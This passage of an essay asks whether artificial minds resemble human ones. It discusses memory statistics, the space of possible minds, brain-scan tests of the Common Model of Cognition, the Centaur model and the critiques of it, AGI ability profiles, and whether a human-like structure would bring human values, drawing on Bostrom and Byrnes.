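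Anderson and Schooler studied *New York Times* headlines, words that adults said to children, and the senders of the e-mail that Anderson received from March 1985 to December 1989. In all three, how recently and how often an item had appeared predicted whether it would appear again, in the same way that recency and frequency predict human recall.

Recall slows as a memory becomes less likely to be useful, because memories with higher odds of being useful come earlier in the queue. A few memories have high odds and a great many have odds near zero, a pattern like that of word frequencies. If the number of memories with odds *x* is proportional to *x*⁻ᵏ, then the number ahead of a memory with odds *q*, and so the time to reach it, is proportional to *q*^−(*k*−1). With *k* = 2, a common value in such distributions, a memory with a quarter of the odds takes four times as long to reach. If the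 odds fall as a power function of time, retrieval time rises as one too.

This is the best of the arguments for convergence, because it starts from measurements of the world and arrives at the curve that ACT-R's formula describes. But it has two limits. First, it depends on the retrieval cost *C*, which a fast index nearly removes. If a retrieval is worth 100, cutting *C* from 1 to 0.0001 lowers the cut-off from a 1% chance of being useful to one in a million. Second, Anderson and Schooler deliberately left the mechanism open, claiming only that whatever memory does parallels a correct statistical inference. Two systems could both follow the curve without sharing any internal structure, so the finding supports behavioural resemblance much more than structural resemblance.

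An AI's forgetting curve would also depend on its surroundings. If a coding agent's files come back into use on a different schedule from words in the news, a well-tuned memory for those files should fade to match the files' schedule.

### The space of possible minds

In a 1984 paper called "The structure of the space of possible minds", the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for one boundary between things that have minds and things that don't. The science writer Philip Ball (2022) quotes him as expecting a richly structured space with "not two but many extremes" and many sharp divisions. Sloman suggested mapping this space by what each kind of mind can and can't do, and thought AI researchers should study squirrels, weaver birds and spiders as well as people.

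Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, uses the idea to warn about predicting AI. All humans share one brain architecture and occupy a tiny dot on his map of possible minds, while the term "AI" covers nearly everything outside the dot. Even if we consider only minds that a trillion bits could specify, there are two to the trillionth power of them, so a claim that all minds do something, or that none do, has that many chances to be false. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as software and argues that the number of possible minds is infinite.

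Yudkowsky added that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia, since people and petunias share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has barely changed in two billion years. Phil Goetz, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, accepted that the space is large but rejected the comparison. He argued that a shared component is weak evidence of how alike two things are overall. Every English document contains the word "the", but that doesn't make *Hamlet* more like a restaurant menu than like a play in another language.

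Yudkowsky's count of possible minds defeats the claim that every general intelligence must be organised like a human mind, but it doesn't show how likely the first ones are to be organised that way. That depends on which of the possible minds people choose to build. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet library books are full of sentences because writers don't pick letters at random. Engineers are also selective, since they want systems that do useful work, on hardware they can afford, with the data they have.

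The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *The space of minds*, gives a better reason to expect differences by comparing the pressures that produce minds. Animals evolved in a physical world where failing at almost any task could mean death, and where social life required them to track allies and rivals. Language models first learn to imitate text. Developers then reward them for solving problems, and companies select the versions that users like. Karpathy thinks this difference in pressure matters more than the difference between brain tissue and computer chips. He also concedes that the contrast is less clear because the models learn from what humans have made, which tends to make them more like us.

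### What software can do that brains can't

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists human limits that a mind running on a computer might escape. Such a mind could run faster than a human one, and even a 10% lead in speed would give it more than an extra month of thinking each year. A person takes two or three decades to become productive, whereas a copy of a trained digital mind could start work immediately. If its skills came in self-contained modules, one copy could learn a skill and pass it to the others.

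Sotala uses Amdahl's law to argue that more hardware doesn't always bring more speed. Under this law, *n* processors speed up a program by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*), where *f* is the fraction of the work that can run in parallel. If *f* is 0.95, a thousand processors make the program only about 20 times faster. Sotala suggests that the extra hardware could instead provide a larger working memory, which would let the mind follow more trains of thought and weigh more considerations at once.

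A digital mind might have senses that humans lack. Our vision extracts what stays the same when the lighting changes, so we see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's proposal for a "codic cortex" that would similarly perceive two differently written programs as the same calculation, in the way we perceive a colour.

Software could still be organised like a brain. Sotala also considers uploads, which are hypothetical human minds transferred to a computer. An upload would have a human structure, yet people could copy it, speed it up and run it without sleep. These advantages remove some reasons for keeping the human design, but they don't make it necessary to abandon it. Many of them also depend on the mind being easy to understand and modify. Copying a language model is trivial, but redesigning how it reasons is much harder because engineers can interpret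 only part of what its parameters do.

Sotala expects digital minds to avoid many human errors too. People often answer a hard question by substituting an easier one without noticing, such as when they predict a company's growth from its growth so far. More intelligent people are less prone to some biases, such as overconfidence and hindsight bias, which suggests that limited computation causes part of the problem. Wang and colleagues would be less ready to call all such habits errors, because they think logic and probability theory describe idealized conditions, and some departures from them may be sensible for any mind short of knowledge and time. A machine in that position could have similar habits for the same reason.

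### Many modules or one learning algorithm

How much we should expect a machine to differ from people depends partly on how much of the human mind is innate. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularized the view that the mind is a collection of special-purpose programs, or modules, which natural selection shaped for problems our ancestors faced, such as recognizing faces, choosing mates or watching for predators. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) adopted their framework for AGI and described general intelligence as a system of specialized processes that depend on one another.

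Cannell argues nearly the opposite, that the brain is a universal learning machine. He thinks evolution supplied a general learning mechanism, a reward system, a rough starting layout and a small library of simple circuits, and that experience supplies the rest. One of his reasons is that genomes can hold only limited information. They can specify every connection in a brain of a thousand neurons, but in a large brain they can specify only how to grow and connect big regions.

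His main evidence comes from brains with unusual inputs. In 2000, researchers rerouted nerves from the eyes of ferrets into the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That region developed features typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as with normal visual cortex. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking and listening to the echoes. Researchers scanned their brains in 2011 and found that the echoes mostly activated "visual" cortex.

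A reader who replied to Cannell's article thought this fell well short of proof. The reader pointed out that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, that damage to one of them can destroy a single ability such as recognizing faces, and that many newborn mammals can do complicated things almost immediately. Neural networks also needed far more examples than people, which suggests that people start with more built in. Cannell answered that damage to hardware also damages the learned software running on it, and that small, short-lived animals gain less from learning and so rely more on inborn circuits, mostly outside the cortex.

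The rewiring experiments are strong evidence that the cortex is flexible, but not that the older parts of the brain are. The ferrets' poorer vision may be due to crude surgery, as Cannell suggests, or the rewired region may have been less suited to processing vision. The dispute is also narrower than it sounds because, as Sotala notes, a "module" need not be inborn or confined to one place in the brain, so a specialised system that is learned can still count as one.

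Griffiths offers a way to combine the two views. In metalearning, an outer loop of training finds good starting settings *θ* for a network, and an inner loop adapts them to each task *t*. A popular version uses a single step of learning:

*φₜ* = *θ* − *α*∇*Lₜ*(*θ*)

Here *Lₜ* measures error on the task, ∇*Lₜ* is the direction in which the error rises fastest and *α* is the size of the step. The outer loop picks the *θ* that gives the lowest total error after each task's step. Evolution resembles the outer loop, and learning within a lifetime resembles the inner one. In ordinary machine learning, one long training run does both jobs. A machine could therefore learn from data some of what people inherit, if the data contain it.

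If most of the mind consists of inborn modules, we should expect an AGI to be quite unlike us unless its designers reproduce those modules. It might lack our intuitions about faces, cheats and relatives, and the biases that come with them. The economist Robin Hanson argues that progress should also be slower if each faculty has to be invented separately.

If Cannell is right, a successful AGI would probably use learning machinery like the brain's, and similar experience would give it a similar mind. He claims that 99.999% of the information in an adult mind is cultural, but shows no calculation. Even he thinks the resemblance depends on training, and he expects the same learner in a dolphin's body to rely on echolocation.

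The strongest systems of late 2026 were built by applying general learning methods at very large scale, much as Cannell expected in 2015. This shows that a machine can become very capable without anyone designing a module for each faculty. It is weaker evidence about the brain, which may have acquired its abilities differently. Cannell also accepts that the brain's reward system is largely inborn, and Steven Byrnes considers that system decisive for values.

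### Five human features compared

A feature of the human mind may come from the demands of the task, from limited resources or from biology, and a simple test separates these sources. If a mind with unlimited computation, storage and time would still need the feature, the task requires it. If the feature would reappear only when the mind ran on an ordinary computer with limited resources, it comes from scarcity. If it would still be missing there, it comes from biology.

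| Feature | From the task | From scarce resources | From biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited working memory | Nothing | Some limit on what the mind considers at once | A limit of a few items |
| Forgetting | Older information tends to matter less | Ranking memories, and deleting some when storage runs out | Losing facts that a person still wants |
| One-at-a-time action | One body can't turn left and right at once | Waiting for shared equipment | Having only one body, and the pace of about 50 milliseconds |
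| Learning from reward | Some standard of better and worse | Learning by trial what can't be worked out beforehand | Rewards such as sweetness and company |
| Emotion | Nothing | Quick appraisals that set priorities | Facial expressions, and fear for a body that has no copy |

*Less is More* (2025) attributes the small size of human working memory to the brain's limited energy supply, but also treats such limits as a useful design principle because they push the brain to break information into simple pieces. An engineer might therefore want to limit working memory even in a system with ample energy. However, Laird found with Soar that an unlimited working memory made complex agents easier to build.

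Whether a general intelligence must forget depends largely on what "forgetting" means. A machine with enough storage can keep every memory and still need to decide which ones to look at first. That ranking is the part of Anderson and Schooler's result most likely to apply to machines.

The argument for taking one action at a time is strong only where actions conflict. Cannell calls action selection the core problem of intelligence, and notes that all vertebrates have the basal ganglia, the brain structures that seem to handle it. But Griffiths points out that a single AI could control several bodies, turning left with one and right with another. Thoughts conflict even less than movements do, so a machine has little reason to copy a strict limit of one mental step at a time.

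Whether a general intelligence needs a reward depends partly on how intelligence is defined. Many researchers define it as skill at maximizing some measure of success, which means every intelligent system needs such a measure. Goertzel and Monroe prefer to stress a system's capacity to change itself and find new goals. Neither definition specifies what counts as success. Infants are born with basic tastes and refine them over the years, and some come to enjoy coffee and beer, while a language model's rewards come from what its developers and users approve of.

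Emotion does several jobs, and a machine could do some of them without the others. Any system that must act quickly could use a fast estimate of danger before it has finished reasoning. Human fear also depends on the fact that people lose what they know when they die. Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger may be no great loss if the victim has already sent its experience to another copy. Sotala says that an AGI might not need boredom, and working tirelessly is an advantage, but a system with limited time still needs some way to detect that it has stopped learning anything useful.

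In every row, scarcity explains the general features and biology explains the specific ones. This agrees with Goertzel's description of the human architecture as one arrangement of general algorithms, adapted to the limits of human brains and bodies. Machines that work under similar limits should resemble us most. Griffiths's example is a space probe that must gather data and make its own decisions with very little power and a slow, narrow link to Earth. An AI in a data centre, with plentiful electricity and thousands of copies that can share what they learn, has far fewer reasons to be organised like us.

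## Tests of artificial systems against human brains and behaviour

The arguments about scarcity and biology predict which human features a machine should share. Researchers have tried to measure how much real systems have in common with people by comparing the layout of a cognitive architecture with brain activity, comparing a model's choices with people's, and scoring AI systems on the abilities that psychologists test in humans.

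### The Common Model and the wiring of the brain

The Common Model of Cognition specifies five parts of a human-like mind and which of them communicate directly. If the human brain has the same layout, the regions that do the work of those parts should influence one another along the same routes. In 2021, Stocco, Sibert and colleagues tested this prediction in *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data*, using brain scans of 200 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain images of healthy young adults. The participants had done tasks that involved memory, reasoning, decisions, emotion, language and social judgement. Three of the paper's seven authors, Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom, had also written the Common Model.

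The researchers matched each part of the model to a brain region: working memory to the prefrontal cortex, procedural memory to the basal ganglia, long-term memory to the temporal lobe, perception to the sensory cortex and action to the motor cortex.

Functional MRI measures changes in blood flow, which follow the activity of neurons. A scan can show that two regions were active together, but not which one influenced the other. Dynamic causal modelling tries to recover the direction by starting from a proposed wiring diagram and checking how well it reproduces the scan. Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, give its central equation as:

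d*y*/d*t* = *Ay* + *Cx*

Here *y* is the activity in each region and *x* stands for outside events, such as a picture appearing on a screen. *C* records how strongly those events drive each region, and *A* records how strongly the regions drive one another. The wiring diagram determines which connections in *A* can exist.

Suppose a diagram has a connection of strength 0.4 from perception to working memory, and activity in working memory fades at a rate of 0.5. If activity is currently 2 in perception and 1 in working memory, then activity in working memory is rising at a rate of 0.4 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3. The software simulates the whole network this way, converts the simulated activity into a blood-flow signal and compares that with the real scan. It then adjusts the strengths and tries again until the match is as close as possible. Researchers repeat this for every diagram they want to compare,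 and they penalise complexity because a diagram with more connections has more ways to fit the data.

Stocco and colleagues compared the Common Model with six rival models from neuroscience, which used the same five regions but connected them differently. In three hub-and-spoke designs, the other regions communicate only through a hub, which is the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia or the temporal lobe. In three hierarchical designs, signals pass in stages from perception to action, with the basal ganglia at a different point in each design. The Common Model fitted far better than all six, within each domain and across all the tasks.

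Sibert and colleagues then looked for the same layout in people at rest. They used scans of 168 people from the same project, each of whom had rested with their eyes open for two 14-minute sessions. Since there were no outside events to put into the equation, the researchers used eight slow waves to represent the brain's spontaneous rhythms and let every wave drive every region. This made it easier to explain the activity without any connections between regions, and so made the test harder for the Common Model.

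The data again favoured the Common Model, on one measure by a factor of more than 10²⁵⁰ over each rival. Statisticians usually call a factor of 150 very strong evidence, but this one is so large because the method assumes that everyone has the same layout and multiplies together the evidence from all 168 people. An average factor of about 31 per person would produce it. A different measure, which allows people to have different layouts, gave a 96.4% probability that the Common Model was the one most likely to fit any given person. The strengths of the connections at rest correlated at 0.83 with their strengths during tasks, about as closely as the tasks correlated with one another.

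The Common Model could beat six rivals and still be wrong, because five regions have 20 possible one-way connections between them, which gives just over a million possible diagrams. It is also very similar to one of the rivals. Sibert and colleagues describe the Common Model as broadly a hub-and-spoke design centred on the prefrontal cortex, with an extra direct connection between perception and action, so its win over that rival mostly shows that the extra connection matters. All seven diagrams left out large parts of the brain, including networks for attention, and in the resting study "perception" covered only vision.

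Because there were few rivals to test, Hake, Sibert and Stocco, in *Inferring a Cognitive Architecture from Multi-Task Neuroimaging Data*, derived a diagram from the data. They used Granger causality, which counts one region as influencing another if the first region's past activity helps to predict the second's present activity better than the second's own past does alone. Of the 25 possible connections, including each region's influence on itself, the derived diagram agreed with the Common Model on 22, more than with any of the six rivals. The data also suggested direct connections from perception and action to long-term memory, which the Common Model lacks. The 22 matches are useful support from a different method, but they aren't an independent replication, because the scans came from the same 200 people.

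Researchers are also still working out what the basal ganglia do in this network. Wapstra, Ketola and colleagues (2022), in *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, compared two versions of the Common Model. In one, the basal ganglia send signals straight to the prefrontal cortex. In the other, they act as a gate, controlling how much information from the senses and long-term memory gets through. The gating version better fitted data from 111 people, 70 of whom had Parkinson's disease. Both versions are compatible with the original Common Model, which therefore leaves much about the brain unspecified. More detailed versions will be difficult to test. *Opportunities and Challenges in Applying Generative Methods* warns that researchers will need methods other than dynamic causal modelling as the Common Model grows.

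These studies are decent evidence that the human brain is laid out roughly as the Common Model proposes. Soar and ACT-R share that layout, so they resemble people in structure, at least at this very coarse level. The scans don't test whether the regions contain anything like production rules or activation formulas. They also can't show that a general intelligence needs this layout, because every brain in the sample was human.

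### Centaur and the prediction of choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, started from behaviour instead. They wanted a single model that could predict what people would do in any experiment that can be described in words. They rewrote each participant's session from 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions and the full history of trials. The resulting collection, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

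The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict those choices, and called the result Centaur. They kept Llama's parameters fixed and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original total. The training took about five days on one processor. They rewarded the model only for predicting people's responses, not the rest of the text.

The researchers scored each prediction as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. They averaged these scores over all the responses, and a lower average is better. Guessing between two options with equal probability scores ln 2, or about 0.69. An average score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.44, or about 64%.

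In the main test, Centaur trained on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and predicted the behaviour of the other 10%. In all but one experiment, it beat cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task. The researchers also tested it on experiments outside the training data. The table gives the scores, with the typical probabilities in brackets.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised cognitive model |
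|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | None available |

Centaur's lead is largest on the three-option game, partly because the specialised model it was compared with had been fitted to a two-option game and did little better than random guessing on the new one. The three-option game was also less new to Centaur than it sounds, because Psych-101 included games with more than three options. The logical reasoning test is more impressive, since the researchers deliberately excluded all such problems from the training data.

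The test with a new story used the two-step task, which psychologists designed to separate two ways of learning. A player picks one of two rockets. Each rocket usually flies to its own planet, but 30% of the time it goes to the other one. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, each with a chance of giving treasure that changes slowly during the game. If a player takes rocket A, lands by chance on rocket B's usual planet and gets treasure, the two ways of learning lead to different next choices. Someone who just repeats choices that led to treasure will take rocket A again, while someone who thinks about how the game works will switch to rocket B, because it is more likely to go to that planet. People do some of each. Centaur had been trained on the version with rockets, and it also predicted people's choices well when the story was about magic carpets.

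Predicting a person's next choice is easier when a model can see all their earlier ones, so Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play some games by itself, with its own choices as the history. In the two-step task, some of its simulated players repeated choices, some planned, and some did both, as in a group of people. In a game about exploring two options, it averaged 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people. Centaur also predicted people's moves in simple economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's moves with only 35%, and the human participants in the original study had shown the same pattern.

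The researchers also tested whether Centaur could help predict response times and brain activity. People usually take longer to respond when they are less certain, and a statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in their response times, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the specialised models. Centaur's internal activity also predicted brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did at every layer the researchers compared. On scans of five people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage was very small and reached statistical significance only when the researchers pooled the layers.

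Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 is mostly about learning and decision-making, that its participants come largely from rich Western countries, and that it leaves out experiments that don't work as text. They also say that Centaur has yet to be turned into a theory of human cognition. Their results are strong evidence of behavioural resemblance across a wide range of laboratory tasks, but it is much more controversial whether they are evidence of structural resemblance.

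### The LAPITHS reply

Da Pelo and colleagues, who developed the LAPITHS framework, accept that Centaur predicts human behaviour well, but they think that inferring human-like mechanisms from this commits the ascription fallacy.

The framework uses the Minimal Cognitive Grid, which combines the functional-structural ratio with two other measures. These are generality, meaning how many kinds of task the system covers, and performance match, meaning how closely its accuracy, errors and timing follow people's. Da Pelo and colleagues applied the grid to Centaur on the two-step task, using four structural constraints from theories of how people do it:

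- Learning from each result as it arrives (weight 1/3). Centaur fails, because its parameters stay fixed during the game.
- Planning with an explicit estimate of where each rocket will go (1/3). Centaur fails, because it has no separate mechanism for this calculation.
- Keeping information between the first choice and the reward (1/6). Centaur passes, because the whole history stays in its context window.
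- Holding only three or four items at once (1/6). Centaur fails, because its context window has no such limit.

Centaur's structural score of 1/6 gives it a ratio of about 4.7, far above the boundary of 1 between mostly structural and mostly functional models. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for performance match, with timing left out, but only 0.37 for generality, because it can't see or move. Its combined score, in which structure counts for half, was 0.42. When Da Pelo and colleagues changed the weights by 30% in either direction, the ratio never fell below about 3.5.

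However, they varied the weights but not the pass-or-fail judgements, which matter more. Centaur changes its choices after each reward because the reward is added to its input text. Da Pelo and colleagues don't count this as incremental learning, since no parameter changes. Counting it would give Centaur a structural score of 1/2 and a ratio of 0.98, just on the human-like side of the boundary. The grid is useful because it makes researchers state their criteria, but here the verdict depends on one debatable decision about what counts as learning.

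Da Pelo and colleagues also tested five general-purpose language models on the two-step task without training them on Psych-101, and let them look up information about the game's rewards. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.54, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 about 0.55, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.56 and DeepSeek-R1 0.58. Centaur's published score on the magic-carpet version was 0.51. The comparison is rough because the researchers had to estimate each model's probabilities by asking it the same question 150 times, while Binz and colleagues could read Centaur's directly.

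A more serious problem is that the models' input included which aliens would give treasure on the current trial, which human players have to guess. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information, the scores rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, close to the 0.693 of a coin toss. So the experiment doesn't show that ordinary language models predict people nearly as well as Centaur from the same evidence. It still supports the more general argument, because a system that reads the answers from a table isn't doing what people do, yet it scored close to Centaur.

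Binz and colleagues' own paper contains a better example, an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of varying reliability. The researchers prompted the language model DeepSeek-R1 to explain the participants' choices. Its explanation was that people picked the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a simple formula, examined the choices that Centaur predicted but the formula missed, and replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies. This improved the formula's score from 181.7 to 71.7 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. A short formula and a network with 70 billion parameters therefore fitted the same choices about equally well, and they can hardly both have the structure of a human mind.

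Da Pelo and colleagues are also right about response times. Centaur's uncertainty comes from the probabilities it gives each choice, so if those match people's choices, its uncertainty will tend to track people's hesitation too. Centaur's running time depends on the hardware and the amount of computation, not on how hard a person would find the choice. In ACT-R, by contrast, the time a task takes follows from the steps in the model.

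Da Pelo and colleagues' reply to the brain-scan result is less convincing. They gave language models a sample pattern of activity across 14 brain regions and asked them to produce a pattern for each decision. These patterns correlated with real scans at up to 0.93, whereas the peak for Centaur was about 0.37. But the models may largely have copied the typical pattern in the sample, as the researchers acknowledge. Some regions are nearly always more active than others in this task, so a model can get a high correlation without predicting anything about a particular decision. Binz and colleagues used a different and harder test, predicting how activity within each region varied. Da Pelo and colleagues' experiment shows that researchers can get high correlations with brain data very easily, but it doesn't explain why the extra training on human choices improved Centaur's predictions.

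### The case for a deeper likeness

Some researchers think that language models and people have mechanisms in common. Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, argued on the podcast Mindscape that prediction is such a powerful way to learn that it leads people and language models to similar representations and procedures. On his view, many features that cognitive scientists once attributed to innate design or accidents of evolution are consequences of learning to predict.

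The evidence comes from peculiarities that psychologists documented in people decades ago and that researchers have since found in AI models:

- **Sentences.** "The horse raced past the barn fell" is grammatical, but most people stumble at the last word, because they have taken "raced" as the main verb. Language models have trouble there too.
- **Lists.** People remember the first and last words of a list better than the middle ones. Recalling one word also brings its neighbours to mind, especially the word that came after it. Language models show the same effects with lists in their prompts.
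- **Visual search.** A green L stands out at once among red Ls. Among red Ls and green Ts, people have to check the letters one by one, and models that process images also find this harder.

These mistakes are better evidence than correct answers, because nobody set out to train the models to make them. But some reveal more about structure than others. Anything that reads a sentence one word at a time and settles on an interpretation early will have trouble with the sentence about the horse and the barn, so that effect may come from the task. The list effects are harder to explain this way, since a model has access to every word of the list. They might reflect a shared mechanism, or the texts that models learn from, if writers tend to put important things at the beginning and end.

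Language models also make mistakes that people don't. The host, the physicist Sean Carroll, brought up their well-known failure to count the Rs in "strawberry". Sripada replied that models receive text in chunks that are usually longer than a letter, so they rarely process individual letters. This explains the error well, and suggests that it comes from the model's input and not from an alien way of reasoning. Sripada also thinks that tallying similarities and differences in behaviour won't settle the matter and that researchers need to look at the mechanisms inside the models, a view Da Pelo and colleagues would share.

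In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) dispute the objection that language models are unlike human minds because they only predict the next word. They argue that a simple objective can lead to a complicated system, since evolution "only" selected humans for producing offspring. The people who wrote the training text also had goals, they add, so a model could predict the text better by learning to represent similar goals. They also reject the claim that cognition is human by definition, noting that scientists made progress once they were willing to attribute emotion and self-awareness to other animals.

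Hussain and colleagues show that we can't rule out a likeness between language models and human minds just by describing how the models are trained. This is a much weaker conclusion than Sripada's, and they explicitly don't argue that language models think like people. By the same reasoning, training on next-word prediction doesn't guarantee human-like mechanisms either.

### Human abilities as a yardstick for AGI

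Another approach is to ignore mechanisms and ask whether an AI system can do everything a human mind can do. In a Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

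Burnell and colleagues propose giving AI systems and people the same unpublished tests for each of ten faculties. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Each system's profile would show the percentage of people it beats on each faculty. The profiles published so far are of hypothetical systems. Good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and the researchers say they are working with academics to build them.

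A profile can show a serious weakness that an average would hide. Suppose a system beats 99% of people on nine faculties but only 5% on the tenth. Its average percentile is almost 90, but it would probably fail at jobs that most people could do. Such an uneven profile would also be unlike a typical human one, because a person who scores well on one mental test tends to score well on others.

*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests for this using ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard psychological classification of human abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 just under 60%. Both did well on general knowledge but scored near zero on storing new long-term memories. Much stronger systems have since replaced those models, so the totals are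 out of date.

The memory result also depends on what counts as the system. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and searchable files as ways of covering up a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. An agent that reads its own notes from last week could therefore fail the first test of memory and pass the second. Burnell and colleagues concede that their approach resembles saying a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

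Tests of separate abilities can also miss how well a system combines them on a real job. Burnell and colleagues consider it critical to test a system on the work it will do when deployed. They think these tests can guide deployment decisions and help predict economic effects, while cognitive tests can help explain why a system failed. A profile of the ten faculties also leaves out speed. A system that fixes a coding bug in six hours is much less useful than one that fixes it in a minute.

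None of these tests gives evidence about how a system is organised. Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system can do, not how it does it, so a system could reach the 99th percentile on all ten faculties with an organisation nothing like ours. They expect that some human processes won't matter for machines and that machines will have some that people lack. They also treat a system's tendencies, including its alignment with human values, as something researchers must measure separately.

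### Where each kind of theory is closer to people

Rosenbloom's distinction between architecture and content helps to explain why different systems do best on different tests. The brain-scan studies compared architectures, and the layout that Soar and ACT-R share did best. Tests of behaviour depend much more on content. Language models have far more content than the classical designs, and most of it comes from people, so it isn't surprising that a tuned model predicts human choices so well.

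Centaur's results don't show that it would beat a complete classical architecture, because it was compared with models of particular kinds of task. A fair comparison would require giving Soar or ACT-R the knowledge to take part in all 160 experiments, including the ordinary knowledge of language and the world that participants bring. Centaur got most of that knowledge from Llama before it was trained on human choices.

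## Whether a human-like structure would bring human-like values

Centaur predicts people's moves in simple economic games fairly well, but that doesn't make it generous or selfish. Brain scans don't help much either, because a kind person and a cruel one could both have the layout that the Common Model of Cognition describes. To judge whether a human-like structure would bring human values, we need to know which parts of the brain those values depend on and whether designers would copy those parts.

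### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

The orthogonality thesis is the best-known argument that ability doesn't guarantee good values. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines it as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and intelligence here is skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. A machine could excel at all three and have a single final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

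Bostrom argues that an intelligent mind would not necessarily reject a pointless goal. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. We might call him irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom makes a similar point about morality. Even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan very well and lack the faculty needed to understand them.

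Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold complicated motives, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But the thesis only concerns which combinations of intelligence and motives are possible, not which are likely, and he notes that a logically possible combination can still be hard to build.

It therefore settles less about a mind with a human-like structure than people sometimes assume. Bostrom thought that if engineers copied a whole human brain into a computer, the copy might inherit the person's motives and keep some of them even after it was made far more intelligent. He warned that the copying or the later changes could corrupt those motives. A designed architecture reproduces only some of what is in a brain, so its values depend a lot on what the designers leave out.

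### Byrnes's account of where human desires come from

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has the most detailed theory of which part matters. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains it for general readers. In outline, it goes like this:

1. More than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, starts out with nothing useful in it and learns throughout life. It builds a model of the world, generates plans and predicts how well they will work.
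2. The hypothalamus and brainstem learn very little. They contain rules that evolved, and they send reward signals to the parts that learn. These rules make up the brain's reward function, which scores pain as bad, eating when hungry as good, and dozens of other things besides.
3. The learning parts come to favour thoughts and plans that they expect to bring reward. A squirrel's cortex learns in much the same way as a person's, but squirrels find burying nuts rewarding and people find company rewarding.
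4. Social instincts such as sympathy are further terms in the same reward function.

The last step is hard to explain because the hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist, yet someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist she admires will probably feel ashamed. Byrnes thinks that circuits in the learning part of the brain, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the hypothalamus and brainstem are about to do. Babies laugh when something seems slightly dangerous but they are basically safe, as when a parent tickles them. A circuit that learns to predict laughter will learn whatever patterns come before it. These patterns become more abstract as the child grows, until a joke can cause laughter. In the same way, shame could at first be triggered by simple cues and later by a mistake in front of an admired scientist.

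Byrnes considers two social terms especially important. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about you. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he estimates that Approval Reward probably affects most people thousands of times a day, often when they are alone and only imagining what their friends would think. For example, someone saving for a car she will buy in three months also feels proud each time she puts money aside, and Byrnes thinks this pride is what keeps her going.

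If he is right, an engineer who reproduced the cortex and wrote a different reward function would get a mind that could think as we do without caring about the same things. Every such architecture allows for a reward function, but the programmer decides what it rewards, as in Soar.

### How well the neuroscience supports him

Asterisk describes several findings that fit this division of the brain. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if those regions contain many specific inborn rules while the cortex runs one general learning method. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and make mice more sociable when they meet again.

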